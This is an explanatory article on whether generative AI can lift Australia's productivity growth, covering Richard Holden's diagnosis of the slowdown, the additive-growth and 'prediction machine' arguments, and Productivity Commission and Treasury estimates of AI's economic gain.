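# Richard Holden on whether generative AI can lift Australia's productivity growth

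## Australia's productivity slowdown and Holden's explanation of it

Productivity growth in Australia has been weak for about two decades, and economists disagree about what could speed it up. One possibility is generative AI, which refers to systems, such as large language models, that produce text, code, images or other content on request. Richard Holden, an economist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), calls AI "our biggest opportunity when it comes to boosting productivity" in UNSW BusinessThink's *Danielle Wood on what Australia gets wrong about productivity*.

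Holden is a Scientia Professor at UNSW Business School and directs the Manos Institute for Cognitive Economics. He has written for the Australian Financial Review, addressed the National Press Club and served as president of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia.

The strength of Holden's answer depends on why productivity growth slowed. A technology as powerful as AI is an obvious remedy if the economy has lacked new technology, but it may help much less if the cause is taxes, rigid labour markets or the growth of care services.

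### Two measures, and why wages depend on them

Labour productivity is the value of output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. It rises when firms use labour and capital better, not when they merely buy more equipment.

Suppose a bakery adds $5,000 of value a week with 100 hours of work, so its labour productivity is $50 an hour. It then expands its equipment by 20%, and the same 100 hours yield $5,500, which raises labour productivity by 10%, to $55. If capital makes up 40% of the bakery's costs, the extra equipment accounts for about 8 percentage points of that increase (40% of 20%), and multifactor productivity has risen by only about 2%. If the bakery had instead achieved the same increase by reorganising its shifts, with no new equipment, both measures would have risen by 10%.

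Wages can grow faster than productivity for a while if employers pay for the difference out of profits, but not indefinitely. Danielle Wood, who chairs the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic and social policy, told UNSW BusinessThink that wages and profits can shift against each other in the short term but move together over time. If the bakery's labour productivity grows by 2% a year, an hour of work that yields $50 today will yield about $61 in ten years. At 0.4% a year it will yield $52, which leaves very little to pay for a lasting wage rise. According to Whittle, in *Does AI actually boost productivity*, four-fifths of the rise in Australian incomes over thirty years came from higher productivity. Australians have also taken some of the benefit as free time, using about 23% of their productivity gains since the 1980s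 to work less and the rest to earn more.

### The record

According to Wood, labour productivity grew by more than 2% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, by 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2015, and by about 0.4% a year in the decade after that, the slowest rate in 60 years. By June 2026, in *Foundations for a flourishing Australia*, Wood (2026) had lowered her figure for the latest decade to 0.3%. In *Productivity update*, her deputy, Robson (2026), put the total rise between June 2014 and June 2026 at 3.6%, which also works out at 0.3% a year.

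Estimates of average productivity growth depend heavily on the years chosen. A ministerial speech that the Treasury (2025) published in July gives an average of 1.1% a year for the decade to 2020, which ends before the large swings of the pandemic years. Holden's figure, in UNSW BusinessThink's *Sustaining Australia’s economic success*, is 1.2% a year since 2005, about half the rate of the 1990s. The average across Wood's two later phases is lower, at roughly 0.85%, probably because Holden gave his figure before the data included the weakest years. By any of these measures, growth has at least halved since its peak.

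The newest statistics are slightly better. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian System of National Accounts, 2025-26 financial year* (2026) shows that gross domestic product (GDP) per hour worked rose 0.5% in 2025–26, after falls of 3.6%, 0.1% and 0.5% in the previous three years. The bureau's quarterly *Australian National Accounts* (2026), released on 2 December, shows a 0.6% rise over the year to the September quarter. All of that rise came in the September quarter, when GDP per hour worked rose 0.9% after slipping over the previous three quarters, so it is weak evidence of a recovery.

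Multifactor productivity growth has slowed in much the same way. Holden, Brungs and colleagues (2026) report in *An Australian Productivity Roadmap for Policymakers* that it was 1.6% a year from the mid-1990s to 2003–04, but only 0.1% in 2023–24. The Productivity Commission's *Annual productivity bulletin 2026* (2026) recorded a fall in multifactor productivity of 0.5% in 2024–25. So besides firms giving their workers too little equipment, Australia has stopped getting much better at using the labour and capital it has.

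### Holden's causes

Holden told UNSW BusinessThink that the slowdown has four causes. There has been no large technological boost since the internet, or perhaps since the personal computer. Rich economies shift towards services, where productivity is harder to raise. Tax policy discourages investment in physical capital (equipment and buildings) and human capital (people's skills). Labour markets are also "not flexible enough".

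Wood credits information and communications technology with about half of American productivity growth in the thirty years to 2005. Holden and his co-authors argue that Australia's strong productivity growth in the 1990s and early 2000s came largely from the same technology, and that its benefits have since tapered off. This explanation also fits the fact that most rich countries slowed together. By Holden's account, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all had weaker labour productivity growth than Australia over ten years, which a purely Australian cause would not easily explain. The Productivity Commission's *Driving productivity growth* (2025) also includes weaker technological advances among its reasons for the slowdown.

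This explanation has two difficulties. Michael Brennan, who heads the e61 Institute, an economic research body, notes that the United States has grown faster than most of its peers since the pandemic, though American firms draw on largely the same inventions. And Wood says that Australia has been slipping further behind the technological frontier, the level of the most advanced economies. That is a failure to use technology that already exists. Holden and his co-authors list "poor technological uptake" among the causes, so the 2026 paper combines the explanation that the world has invented less that is useful with the explanation that Australian firms have been slow to use what it did invent. The distinction matters because a new technology addresses the shortage of useful inventions but could leave Australian firms just as slow to adopt them.

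There is broad agreement that the growth of services has weighed on Australia's productivity, but some doubt about how much. Wood (2025) reported in *Growth mindset* that the care and support workforce had recently grown three times as fast as total employment. Because measured labour productivity in care is low, the sector's expansion pulls down the national average. According to Robson's figures, labour productivity rose 7.5% in the market sector between June 2014 and June 2026 but fell 2.5% in the non-market sector, which covers public administration, education, health and care.

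Part of that fall may come from how output is measured. When the Commission's researchers adjusted for how well patients with major diseases fared after treatment, they found much larger gains than the official statistics record. But the market sector's 7.5% is only about 0.6% a year, so most of the slowdown would still need explaining even if the non-market sector were excluded.

Holden argues that Australia's tax system holds back productivity by discouraging investment. The company tax rate is 30% for all but smaller businesses, and it has gone from among the lowest in the rich world to among the highest because other countries cut theirs. Holden and his co-authors argue that the burden falls hardest on foreign investors, who do not receive the credits that Australian shareholders get for tax the company has already paid. They put business investment at 12% of GDP, roughly 3 percentage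 points below its 2000–2019 average. In their view, personal income tax similarly damages human capital by lowering the reward for working more, changing jobs or acquiring skills.

The Commission agrees with the company tax half of this argument. Wood called the headline rate uncompetitive and said the system imposes its highest costs on risky, long-lived investment, the kind most likely to raise productivity. But she added that investment has slowed for many reasons. Holden's own international comparison is another reason for caution. If other rich countries cut their company taxes while Australia did not, and many of them still grew more slowly than Australia, the tax rate can hardly be the main cause of the slowdown.

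Labour-market inflexibility is the least settled of the four. The best evidence for it concerns how often workers change jobs. Holden and his co-authors cite work by Andrews and Hansell, who found that workers have moved from less productive to more productive firms more slowly since 2012, and who attribute about a quarter of the drop in labour productivity growth to this. Holden had pointed to the same problem in *The rising isolation of the island nation*, a March 2025 report from the e61 Institute and UNSW, which he and Brennan co-authored. UNSW's summary of the report, *Major economic policy shifts needed to navigate 'new global order'*, lists low job mobility and a growing care sector as the productivity challenges.

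However, inflexible labour markets are only one possible cause of low mobility. People may stay put because workplace rules make hiring and reorganising costly, or because they cannot afford a house near a better job, and the 2026 paper attributes a good share of the problem to housing costs and stamp duty (a tax on buying property). The Commission counts declining dynamism as a cause of the slowdown but does not go as far as Holden on labour markets. Wood said it had largely avoided the industrial relations debate over how income should be split between workers and owners, although she does not want enterprise agreements, the workplace deals that set pay and conditions, to stop firms adopting new tools.

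### What the 2026 paper adds

The May 2026 paper adds other causes. Business spending on research and development fell from 1.3% of GDP in 2009–10 to 0.9% in 2019–20, while it rose in other rich countries. Economic dynamism, the rate at which firms open and close and at which workers and money move to better uses, has declined since about 2005. Fewer businesses enter or leave their markets, and dominant firms face less pressure to innovate. Holden and his co-authors also attribute almost 15% of the slowdown to slower growth in world trade, and they blame governments for avoiding difficult reform for more than two decades.

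Adding these shares together can count the same lost growth more than once, because Holden and his co-authors attribute part of the fall in research spending to weaker competition, which is itself a symptom of lower dynamism. They also cite an estimate that weaker management leaves Australian productivity 9.8% behind that of the United States. That is a gap in the level of productivity, so it explains a slowdown in growth only if it has been widening.

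The Commission agrees with much of this longer list, including low investment, reduced dynamism and policymakers' fading interest in growth. Wood cites OECD research suggesting that the market-opening reforms of the 1980s and 1990s added about 0.25 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, a benefit that has since faded. That is useful but modest compared with the fall of more than 1.6 points from the peak years to the latest decade. Brennan sees some truth in the claim that Australia has lost its appetite for reform, but thinks it is hard to prove.

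Holden and his co-authors call the causes of Australia's productivity slowdown "varied and contested", and Brennan sees no single, simple explanation. In a 2026 report for Capital Brief, Brandon How quoted Robson on the "many possible reasons" for weak multifactor productivity, including slower growth in the workforce's skills.

### Which causes AI could reach

AI could most directly supply the missing technological boost, and Holden is optimistic partly because he thinks it could be the next advance on the scale of electrification or the computer. It might also reduce the drag from services. In a speech that the Treasury (2026) published on 1 September, the Treasurer suggested that AI could raise productivity in services more than earlier technologies, whose gains usually stayed within industries that trade internationally. Wood is also hopeful, and gives staff rostering and identifying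 patients at risk of falls as examples. But she expects a limit to what AI can do in care, because people want other people to look after them.

AI does not directly address the tax and labour-market causes of the slowdown. A company rebuilding its operations around AI must still invest in equipment, software and training, and if Holden is right about company tax, the present rate discourages that investment like any other. Its employees still face the same income tax when deciding whether to retrain. If the new methods need fewer people in one firm and more in another, workers will have to change jobs, which they have been doing less often. Holden's diagnosis therefore gives him reason to expect much from AI, but also to doubt that Australia will get the full benefit without the changes he wants to tax and research funding.

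## Holden's argument that AI could be the next large step in productivity

Holden and his co-authors make their case for AI in one page of the May 2026 paper. They start from evidence that productivity grows by fixed amounts rather than compounding, which would mean that a rich economy needs an occasional very large innovation to keep growing quickly. They think AI is most likely to be the next one. But they expect only modest gains from AI tools alone, and argue that the large gains will come when organisations rebuild their work around those tools.

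### Growth by constant amounts

Growth theory usually assumes that productivity compounds. If multifactor productivity is A and grows at a rate g, next year's level is A × (1 + g), and the same percentage brings a bigger gain every year. In *Additive Growth*, the New York University economist Thomas Philippon (2022) found that linear growth fits the historical data better. Next year's level is then A + b, where b is a fixed amount. The table compares the two models for an economy that starts at 100.

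| Year | Level, adding 2 a year | Growth rate when adding 2 a year | Level, with 2% compound growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0% | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 1.7% | 122 |
| 25 | 150 | 1.3% | 164 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.0% | 269 |

The two economies are nearly the same size for the first decade. After fifty years, the compounding economy is about a third richer. The other still adds 2 a year, but by then that is only 1% of its output.

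In a test described in *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, Philippon fitted an exponential curve to productivity between 1947 and 1983, then extended it to 2019. The curve rose well above actual productivity, while a straight line followed the data closely. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) later used a statistical method to compare the two models. For the United States, the results favoured the additive, or straight-line, model even when they initially gave it a low probability. Professional forecasts also fitted the additive model.

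In this model, large innovations can change b, the yearly gain. According to *Additive Growth*, the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Between changes, the growth rate gradually falls. Suppose the economy in the table has reached 200, and an innovation raises its yearly gain from 2 to 3. Growth jumps from 1% to 1.5%, then fades to about 1.1% over the next 25 years. For growth to return to 2% when the economy is at 200, the yearly gain would have to double from 2 to 4. Holden and his co-authors therefore conclude that without big innovations "we actually get very modest growth".

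Their own examples of such innovations are electrification and the personal computer, but the personal computer fits Philippon's evidence badly. He finds American productivity growth stable, with the last change in the size of the yearly gains around 1930, so by his measure computers and the internet sustained those gains without increasing them. The additive model therefore gives little reason to expect a leap from AI unless its effect is closer to that of electrification than to that of the computer.

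The additive model also explains only a small part of Australia's slowdown. If multifactor productivity had kept rising by the same amount each year after 2003–04, its growth rate would have fallen only from 1.6% to about 1.2% two decades later. The actual twenty-year average was 0.3%, according to the paper. Australia's yearly gains must therefore have shrunk, as Philippon finds they did in the euro area from the late 1990s, and the model does not explain why.

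The finding also faces more general objections. As The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, economists cannot observe multifactor productivity directly, so they calculate it as a residual, the growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. It therefore includes any error in measuring those contributions. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve, and a model that allows for changes in slope without predicting them is easier to fit to past growth than to use for forecasting. Finally, the finding concerns multifactor productivity, whereas wages depend on output per hour. Firms normally invest more as multifactor productivity rises, which raises output per hour further, so Philippon's model predicts ever larger yearly gains in living standards even as percentage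 growth falls towards zero.

Michael Brennan of the e61 Institute gave UNSW BusinessThink a different reason for modest growth. Recent advances have often needed many more highly educated researchers than earlier ones did, so research itself may have become less productive. A new general-purpose technology, which firms can use across most of the economy and which prompts further inventions, would be valuable in that case too. The case for AI therefore does not depend on Philippon being right. His finding mainly makes such a technology more important, because it implies that small improvements will not compound into large ones.

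### AI as the leading candidate

Holden and his co-authors write that if any innovation is likely to be the next big step in productivity, "it is surely artificial intelligence". They do not compare AI with other candidates, such as advances in energy or biology, or estimate how large the step would be.

Danielle Wood of the Productivity Commission gives a stronger reason than the paper does. She told UNSW BusinessThink that AI could speed up innovation itself, in fields from medicine to climate technology. In Philippon's terms, that would raise b directly. A tool that only made existing office work cheaper would raise the level of productivity once, and growth would then return to its old path.

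Broadband added about one percentage point a year to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), which compares that figure with scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. GDP grows by 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, where unemployment also reaches 12%. The article criticises such studies because nearly all of them cover how AI could affect supply, and few cover what people would want the extra output for. That criticism also applies to Holden's argument, since cheaper production raises the value of output only if people want to buy more of it.

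Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, doubts that AI will lift productivity growth even as much as computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) writes that American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge faded. It rose at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but a productivity measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder rose by only 0.2% over the year. Frey argues that AI, though not a weak technology, creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. His figures stop at the end of 2025, however, and would look much the same if the gains were merely late.

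Other economists think the gains have begun. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a co-author of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, softens its title to "probably here" in the next line. It also describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist sceptical about recent technology. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. Holden and his co-authors cite Gordon on the fading benefits of the digital revolution, and Brynjolfsson for the view that new technology brings gains when skills and business practices change with it.

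### Cheap prediction

The last part of the argument comes from Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists who call AI systems "prediction machines". In an interview for UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Gans explained that economists make sense of a new technology by asking what it makes cheap. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and people then found they could use it for many tasks nobody had thought of as arithmetic. The three economists concluded that AI was doing the same for prediction, by which they mean using available information to estimate missing information. Banks already used prediction to catch card fraud, but driving became a prediction problem only once prediction was good enough.

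A prediction is one part of a decision. Gans uses the example of carrying an umbrella, with illustrative numbers added here. If it rains on three days in ten, and a commuter would pay $10 to avoid getting wet and $2 to avoid carrying an umbrella, the best rule without a forecast is to carry it every day, at a cost of $2 a day. A perfect forecast lets the commuter replace that rule with a daily decision and carry the umbrella only when it rains, which cuts the average cost to 60 cents a day. The $10 and $2 values, which the three economists call judgement, depend on what the commuter cares about and can't come from the forecast.

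Many organisations run on rules of this kind, and some have constructed buildings to accommodate them. Gans regards the modern airport terminal, with its shops and lounges, as a costly way of coping with travellers who cannot predict how long it will take to reach the airport and clear security. Hospitals keep patients for another day of observation because doctors are waiting for information. Better predictions of who can safely go home would free beds, but only if hospitals also changed how they discharge patients and care for them afterwards.

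Goldfarb distinguishes two ways of using AI. In a point solution, a firm keeps its existing workflow and gives one human task to a machine. He says in IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* that the firm can then at best do what it has always done, "but a little bit better". In a system solution, the firm designs a new workflow that would not have made sense before. According to VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential*, the three economists expected system solutions to come first from start-ups, which have no old workflow to protect.

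System solutions are slow because one change forces others. Gans imagines Amazon predicting demand so well that it ships goods before customers order them. He thinks such predictions are achievable for many products, and that the hard part would be redesigning the company's logistics to handle returns. Goldfarb (2022) points out in *Power and Prediction* that separating prediction from the rest of a decision can also change who has power over it, which gives the people who have that power now a reason to resist.

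### Factories and racing yachts

Holden and his co-authors borrow two examples from the three economists. The first is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and belts and pulleys carried the power to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, so owners stacked them on several floors. When electric power arrived in the 1890s, factories that swapped the steam engine for an electric one gained some efficiency because electricity loses less energy in transmission.

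The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. The Irish Times (2022) recounts that this meant redesigning the drills and cutters, then rethinking the whole factory from scratch. A factory could now stand far from water and spread over a single floor, with the machines in the order the work required. Henry Ford's production line for the Model T depended on these changes, and it came decades after electricity had shown its commercial promise. The change Philippon dates to around 1930 also fits a delay of that length.

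The second example is Emirates Team New Zealand, which won the America's Cup yacht race in 2021. In the paper's account, the team ran AI simulations around the clock to find the best racing tactics. The crew learned a good deal, but the team gained most when it realised that it could improve the boat's design by studying how design and tactics affected each other.

McKinsey, whose consultants built the system, gives a different order of events in *Flying across the sea, propelled by AI*. The aim from the start was to test designs faster. The team already had a simulator, which had helped it win in 2017, but several sailors had to operate it together, and they were often training or travelling. In 2019 McKinsey began building a bot to replace them. The bot could sail a straight line after two weeks, and about eight weeks later it was beating the sailors. A thousand copies then ran in parallel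 to test hydrofoils, the underwater wings that lift the hull clear of the water. McKinsey says this made the design process ten times as fast. The sailors began copying the bot's manoeuvres only afterwards.

So the crew removed a known bottleneck in their design process, rather than starting with a tactical aid and stumbling on a better way of designing boats. A Harvard Business Review account, reproduced in Scuttlebutt's *Is tech turning sailors into passengers?* (2022), still supports the paper's main point. Simulators had long helped with design, while people worked out the manoeuvres by hand, and the bot allowed the team to improve both together. But the setting was unusually favourable. Unlike a hospital that wants to redesign its wards, the team had well-understood physics, an existing simulator and agreement that faster was better.

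The yacht example also has little to do with language models, which the paper introduces a few lines earlier. The bot used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error and typically does not rely only on historical data, according to McKinsey's *It's time for businesses to chart a course for reinforcement learning*. The bot did more than predict, because it chose how to adjust 14 sail and boat controls and received a score for the result.

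### Whether the description fits AI agents

That difference matters more now that firms use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most agents are built around a language model, which still works by predicting the next piece of text. Some of that text is commands, which other software runs. The software feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. Gans is therefore right that the mechanism is "still prediction", although he concedes that nobody foresaw what it would be useful for.

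The term "prediction machine" describes the economics less well. In the original scheme, as Bryan and Gans put it in *Training AI for when humans will use it*, "AI predicts; humans use its predictions to make decisions". But an agent that writes and tests a program makes hundreds of small choices that no person reviews. Human judgement still matters, but people exercise it when they set the goal and limits and when they check the finished work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the older models "dangerously incomplete", partly because in them cheap machine output turns directly into value.

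The economists who coined the phrase have partly moved beyond it. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model AI as a supplier of new knowledge. In their model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, while "geniuses", human or artificial, answer new questions at a cost that rises with the distance from that knowledge. At first, human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where they keep the largest advantage over AI. In the long run, AI may displace routine knowledge workers entirely. Yet in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation published the same year (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still described AI as cheap prediction and said that only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

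Holden's argument still holds after this change because it depends only on the claim about redesign. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans as warning that an AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production" because of poor data, governance or human factors, so firms will still need pilots and audits. However, agents weaken the contrast between small and large gains, because even a firm that has reorganised nothing may save much more time by handing over a week's work than by handing over one step of a workflow. Agents may also make redesign cheaper by doing some of it, such as rewriting old software that prevents a process from changing.

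### A large gain that may come slowly

Holden's phrase "our biggest opportunity" sounds more confident than the paper's executive summary, which warns that AI's benefits "will take time to accrue" and will differ between industries. Holden and his co-authors add that new technologies will deliver their full benefits only alongside better skills and changes in industry practice. These cautions are compatible with Holden's phrase, which concerns the eventual size of the gain rather than its timing or conditions. The argument about redesign also implies a delay.

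The length of the delay matters a great deal for Australian wages. Electricity took roughly four decades. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its largest effects would arrive in the 2060s. There is good reason to expect AI to be faster, because a firm can start using it over the internet without putting up a new building. But staff must still learn new jobs and managers must still agree on new procedures, and neither process has sped up the way software has.

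The expected delay also makes the argument hard to refute early on, because its supporters can always reply that the redesign is not finished. The fairest test is to compare companies that reorganised around AI with companies that simply bought it. If the first group gained no more than the second, that would seriously weaken the argument, however large the national gain.

### What Holden has said elsewhere

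Holden was optimistic about AI before the 2026 paper. Capital Brief interviewed him when his book *Money in the 21st Century* was new, under the headline *Economist Richard Holden on his AI optimism*. In September 2025 he wrote a column for the Australian Financial Review, *The Australian Government Must Resist the Temptation to Build Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* (Holden, 2025), arguing against "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds for itself. Its standfirst calls the idea that the government will compete with companies such as OpenAI and Google "flat-out delusional". The column is consistent with the later paper, which attributes the gains to using AI well and does not call for Australia to build its own models.

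Before the paper appeared, he also told UNSW BusinessThink that Australia should avoid "knee-jerk regulation" while nobody yet knows how far AI can go. His three main priorities for productivity in that article were a competitive company tax rate, a shift from taxing income to taxing consumption, and more investment in research. None is specific to AI, which fits the paper's view that the government's main task on AI is not to interfere.

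Holden shows no sign of having changed his mind about AI's importance or about regulation. The 2026 paper adds the emphasis on redesign and the warning about delay, but because it has four authors, neither addition is clear evidence of a shift in his own thinking. Holden has made no known numerical forecast of how much AI will add to productivity, or when. The figure in the article where he calls AI the biggest opportunity is the Productivity Commission's.

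## How large a gain the Productivity Commission and Treasury expect

The Productivity Commission expects AI to raise Australian labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years. The estimate comes from *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry the Treasurer requested. The Commission values the gain at $116 billion, or $4,400 a person, in 2023–24 prices. The $116 billion is 4.3% of one year's GDP, so it is how much larger yearly output would be by the end of the decade, not the sum of ten years of gains. Pollock's *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (2025) reported the same percentage from the interim report in August, so the Commission did not revise it for the final report in December.

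### How the Commission reached its figure

The Commission started from a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expects only a small gain from AI over the next decade. The Commission and Acemoglu both use Hulten's theorem, which holds that the rise in multifactor productivity across the economy equals the share of activity affected multiplied by the average gain in that activity. If AI made a tenth of the economy 20% more productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by 2%.

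Acemoglu took 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of economic activity. Early experiments had found labour savings of about 27%. He lowered this to 21.5% because AI helps less with difficult tasks, then multiplied it by labour's share of income in the affected industries (53.5%) to get a productivity gain of 11.5%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives a gain of 0.53% across the economy. Economists also quote 0.66% from the same work, which leaves out the adjustment for difficult tasks.

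The Commission kept the 20% exposure and the 21.5% labour saving but changed two other assumptions. The first is how often AI is worth using. Acemoglu's 23% came from a computer vision study of whether a single firm would profit from automating a task at 2022 computing prices. The same study found that 88% of tasks would be worth automating if one system could serve the whole United States. Other researchers calculated that falling computing costs would make half of the tasks profitable for single firms to automate within a decade. The Commission assumed that half of all uses would be custom systems, profitable 50% of the time, and half would be ready-made products, profitable 90% of the time. The average is 70%, so with 20% exposure, AI would be used in 14% of economic activity.

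The Commission's second change was to count savings in capital as well as labour, whereas Acemoglu counted only labour. If AI lets eight programmers do the work of ten, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The Commission assumed that half of all uses save only labour, for a gain of 11.4%, and that the other half save both labour and capital, for a gain of 21.5%. Applying the average gain of 16.4% to 14% of activity gives a 2.3% rise in multifactor productivity.

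The Commission converted this 2.3% into a labour productivity gain of 4.3% by dividing it by labour's share of national income, 0.53. The division allows for the extra equipment and buildings that firms normally add when productivity rises. Nearly half of the 4.3% gain therefore depends on new investment, which Holden thinks Australia's company tax discourages.

Both averages are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If every firm had to build its own system and saved only labour, the Commission's formula would give 1.1% instead of 2.3%. If every firm bought a ready-made product and saved capital too, it would give 3.9%.

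The Commission defends the higher adoption figure by noting that a chatbot subscription costs about $40 a month, while a 1% rise in an average worker's productivity is worth about $150 a month. That is persuasive about the price of the software, but it leaves out the cost of retraining staff and changing procedures, which Holden considers the hard part.

The Commission says the gain will probably exceed 2.3%, but acknowledges considerable uncertainty. Estimates in the studies it reviewed range from 0.5% to 13%, and even the lowest would add about $26 billion to GDP. It also cites an American survey in which AI was already saving 1.4% of working hours, although saved hours raise output only if people use them to produce something. Some gains may never appear in official statistics, which tend to miss free products and improvements in quality.

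### What the gain would do to yearly growth

The Commission's estimated gain of 4.3% is a total over ten years. Spread evenly, it would add about 0.42 percentage points to growth each year. Labour productivity has recently grown by about 0.4% a year, so this would roughly double the rate to 0.8%, still well under half the peak rate of more than 2%.

At the bakery in the earlier example, an hour of work that yields $50 today would yield about $54 in ten years, compared with $52 without AI and $61 at the 2% rate. This assumes everything else continues as before. If weak investment or the growth of care services lowers productivity further, the national figure might hardly improve even if AI delivers all that the Commission expects.

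### Why other estimates are so different

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but estimated a gain of 6.8% over ten years, roughly ten times his 0.66%. They assumed that AI would improve 30% of economic activity, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%, and that the average gain there would be 22.8%, compared with his 14.4% before he allowed for difficult tasks. The first difference multiplies the result by about 6.5 and the second by about 1.6. So the dispute is mostly about how much work firms will find worth giving to AI, and less about how well AI does it. Aghion and Bunel's own range is 0.7% to 12.4%, and its low end is close to Acemoglu's figure.

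These numbers are easy to misread because Aghion and Bunel state their result as 0.68% *a year* and Acemoglu states his as 0.66% *a decade*.

In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026), two economists at Victoria University in Melbourne, estimate a much larger gain: a 29.8% rise in Australia's GDP from generative AI over the long run, or roughly two decades. Their model divides the economy into 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a person working alone, a person assisted by AI, or full automation. Wages, prices and investment then adjust until supply matches demand in every market. In the main simulation, AI assists people with 46.7% of the tasks they now do alone and takes over another 9.1%.

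About a third of the 29.8% gain comes from doing tasks more productively. The rest comes from added capital and from workers and money moving to better uses. That third is about 10% of GDP over two decades, or roughly 0.5% a year. This is about twice the Commission's multifactor productivity figure of 0.23% a year. The two annual rates are not exactly comparable, but much of the gap between 4.3% and 29.8% comes from the longer period and the larger response of investment.

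The investment also has to be paid for, so household consumption, which Lennox and Dixon use to measure welfare, rises by 16.2%, a little over half as much as GDP. The consumption figure is a better guide to what Australians would notice. The result also depends heavily on how unevenly AI's benefits are spread across tasks. When Lennox and Dixon assumed that exceptionally large gains were more common, the rise in GDP roughly doubled. Their model compares two settled economies, so it shows little about how quickly Australia could get from one to the other.

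The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Estimate | What rises | Total gain | Average a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Multifactor productivity | 0.53–0.66% over 10 years | 0.05–0.07% | Labour saved on existing tasks |
| Productivity Commission | Multifactor productivity | 2.3% over 10 years | 0.23% | Labour and some capital saved on existing tasks |
| Productivity Commission | Labour productivity | 4.3% over 10 years | 0.42% | The same, plus the investment that normally follows |
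| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | Multifactor productivity | 6.8% over 10 years | 0.68% | Savings on existing tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Multifactor productivity | 8–13% over 10 years | 0.8–1.3% | Gains like those from earlier technological revolutions |
| Lennox and Dixon | GDP, with a fixed workforce | 29.8% over about 20 years | 1.3% | Task savings, new capital, and workers changing jobs |

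The consultancy EY has since published figures very close to the Commission's. According to EY's *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia’s economy* (2026), AI could add $95 billion to $116 billion to the economy by 2036 and raise multifactor productivity by 2.0% to 2.4%. The agreement may be weaker support than it looks, because EY describes the rise in productivity as underpinning the rise in GDP, so its modelling may have begun from a similar assumption.

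Several of the estimates are based on old technology. Acemoglu relied on 2022 computing prices and on experiments with early AI tools, and Aghion and Bunel published in 2024. The Commission reported at the end of 2025 but kept Acemoglu's exposure and labour-saving figures, so its estimate is also based on AI from 2024 or earlier. The Commission acknowledges that most of the evidence on tasks comes from older models and that the gains have been growing. For example, a 2025 study found that newer models could improve the quality of complex legal work, which earlier models could not. Lennox and Dixon used scores published in 2025 by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, for how far AI could assist or automate each occupation.

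None of these estimates draws on experience with the AI agents of late 2026, so the savings they assume for each task are probably too low. The share of tasks that Acemoglu and the Commission count as exposed, 20%, is probably too low as well. The estimated national gain within ten years may not be too low by the same proportion, because a better model does not by itself make a hospital or a bank change how it works any faster.

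### Treasury's assumption of 1.2% a year

Treasury assumes that labour productivity will grow by 1.2% a year over the long term, from all causes. It kept that assumption in an analysis of AI prepared for the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, and made public at the start of September 2026. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, quotes Treasury's view that the Commission's estimates imply AI will supply "some, but not all" of that growth. The 0.42 points calculated above would be about a third of it.

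Treasury's wording rules out crediting AI with the whole 1.2%, as some press reports have done. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* did so, and Switzer (2026), in *2065*, wrote loosely of getting "1.2% productivity growth from AI".

Treasury described two other outcomes. If AI speeds up innovation at the global frontier and the results spread to Australia, long-term productivity growth could reach 1.5% to 2% a year. If innovation and its spread are weak and other problems hold the economy back, growth could stay at 0.5% to 0.8%, which Treasury considers its current underlying rate.

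Over the 40 years that an Intergenerational Report covers, growth of 1.2% a year would raise output per hour by 61%. The better case would raise it by 81% to 121%, and the worse case by only 22% to 38%.

Whether AI could lift growth to 1.2% on its own depends on the starting point. Adding the Commission's 0.42 percentage points to Treasury's underlying rate gives 0.9% to 1.2%, so AI would close most or all of the gap. Adding it to the growth Australia recorded over the past decade gives only 0.7% or 0.8%. Treasury wrote that reaching 1.2% "requires a significant improvement in growth".

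Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, released on 21 September, opens with a chapter on AI and calls it a defining influence on the economy over the next 40 years. Treasury projects that GDP will grow by an average of 2% a year, down from 3% over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will age and grow more slowly. It expects real income per person to be 55% higher by 2065–66.

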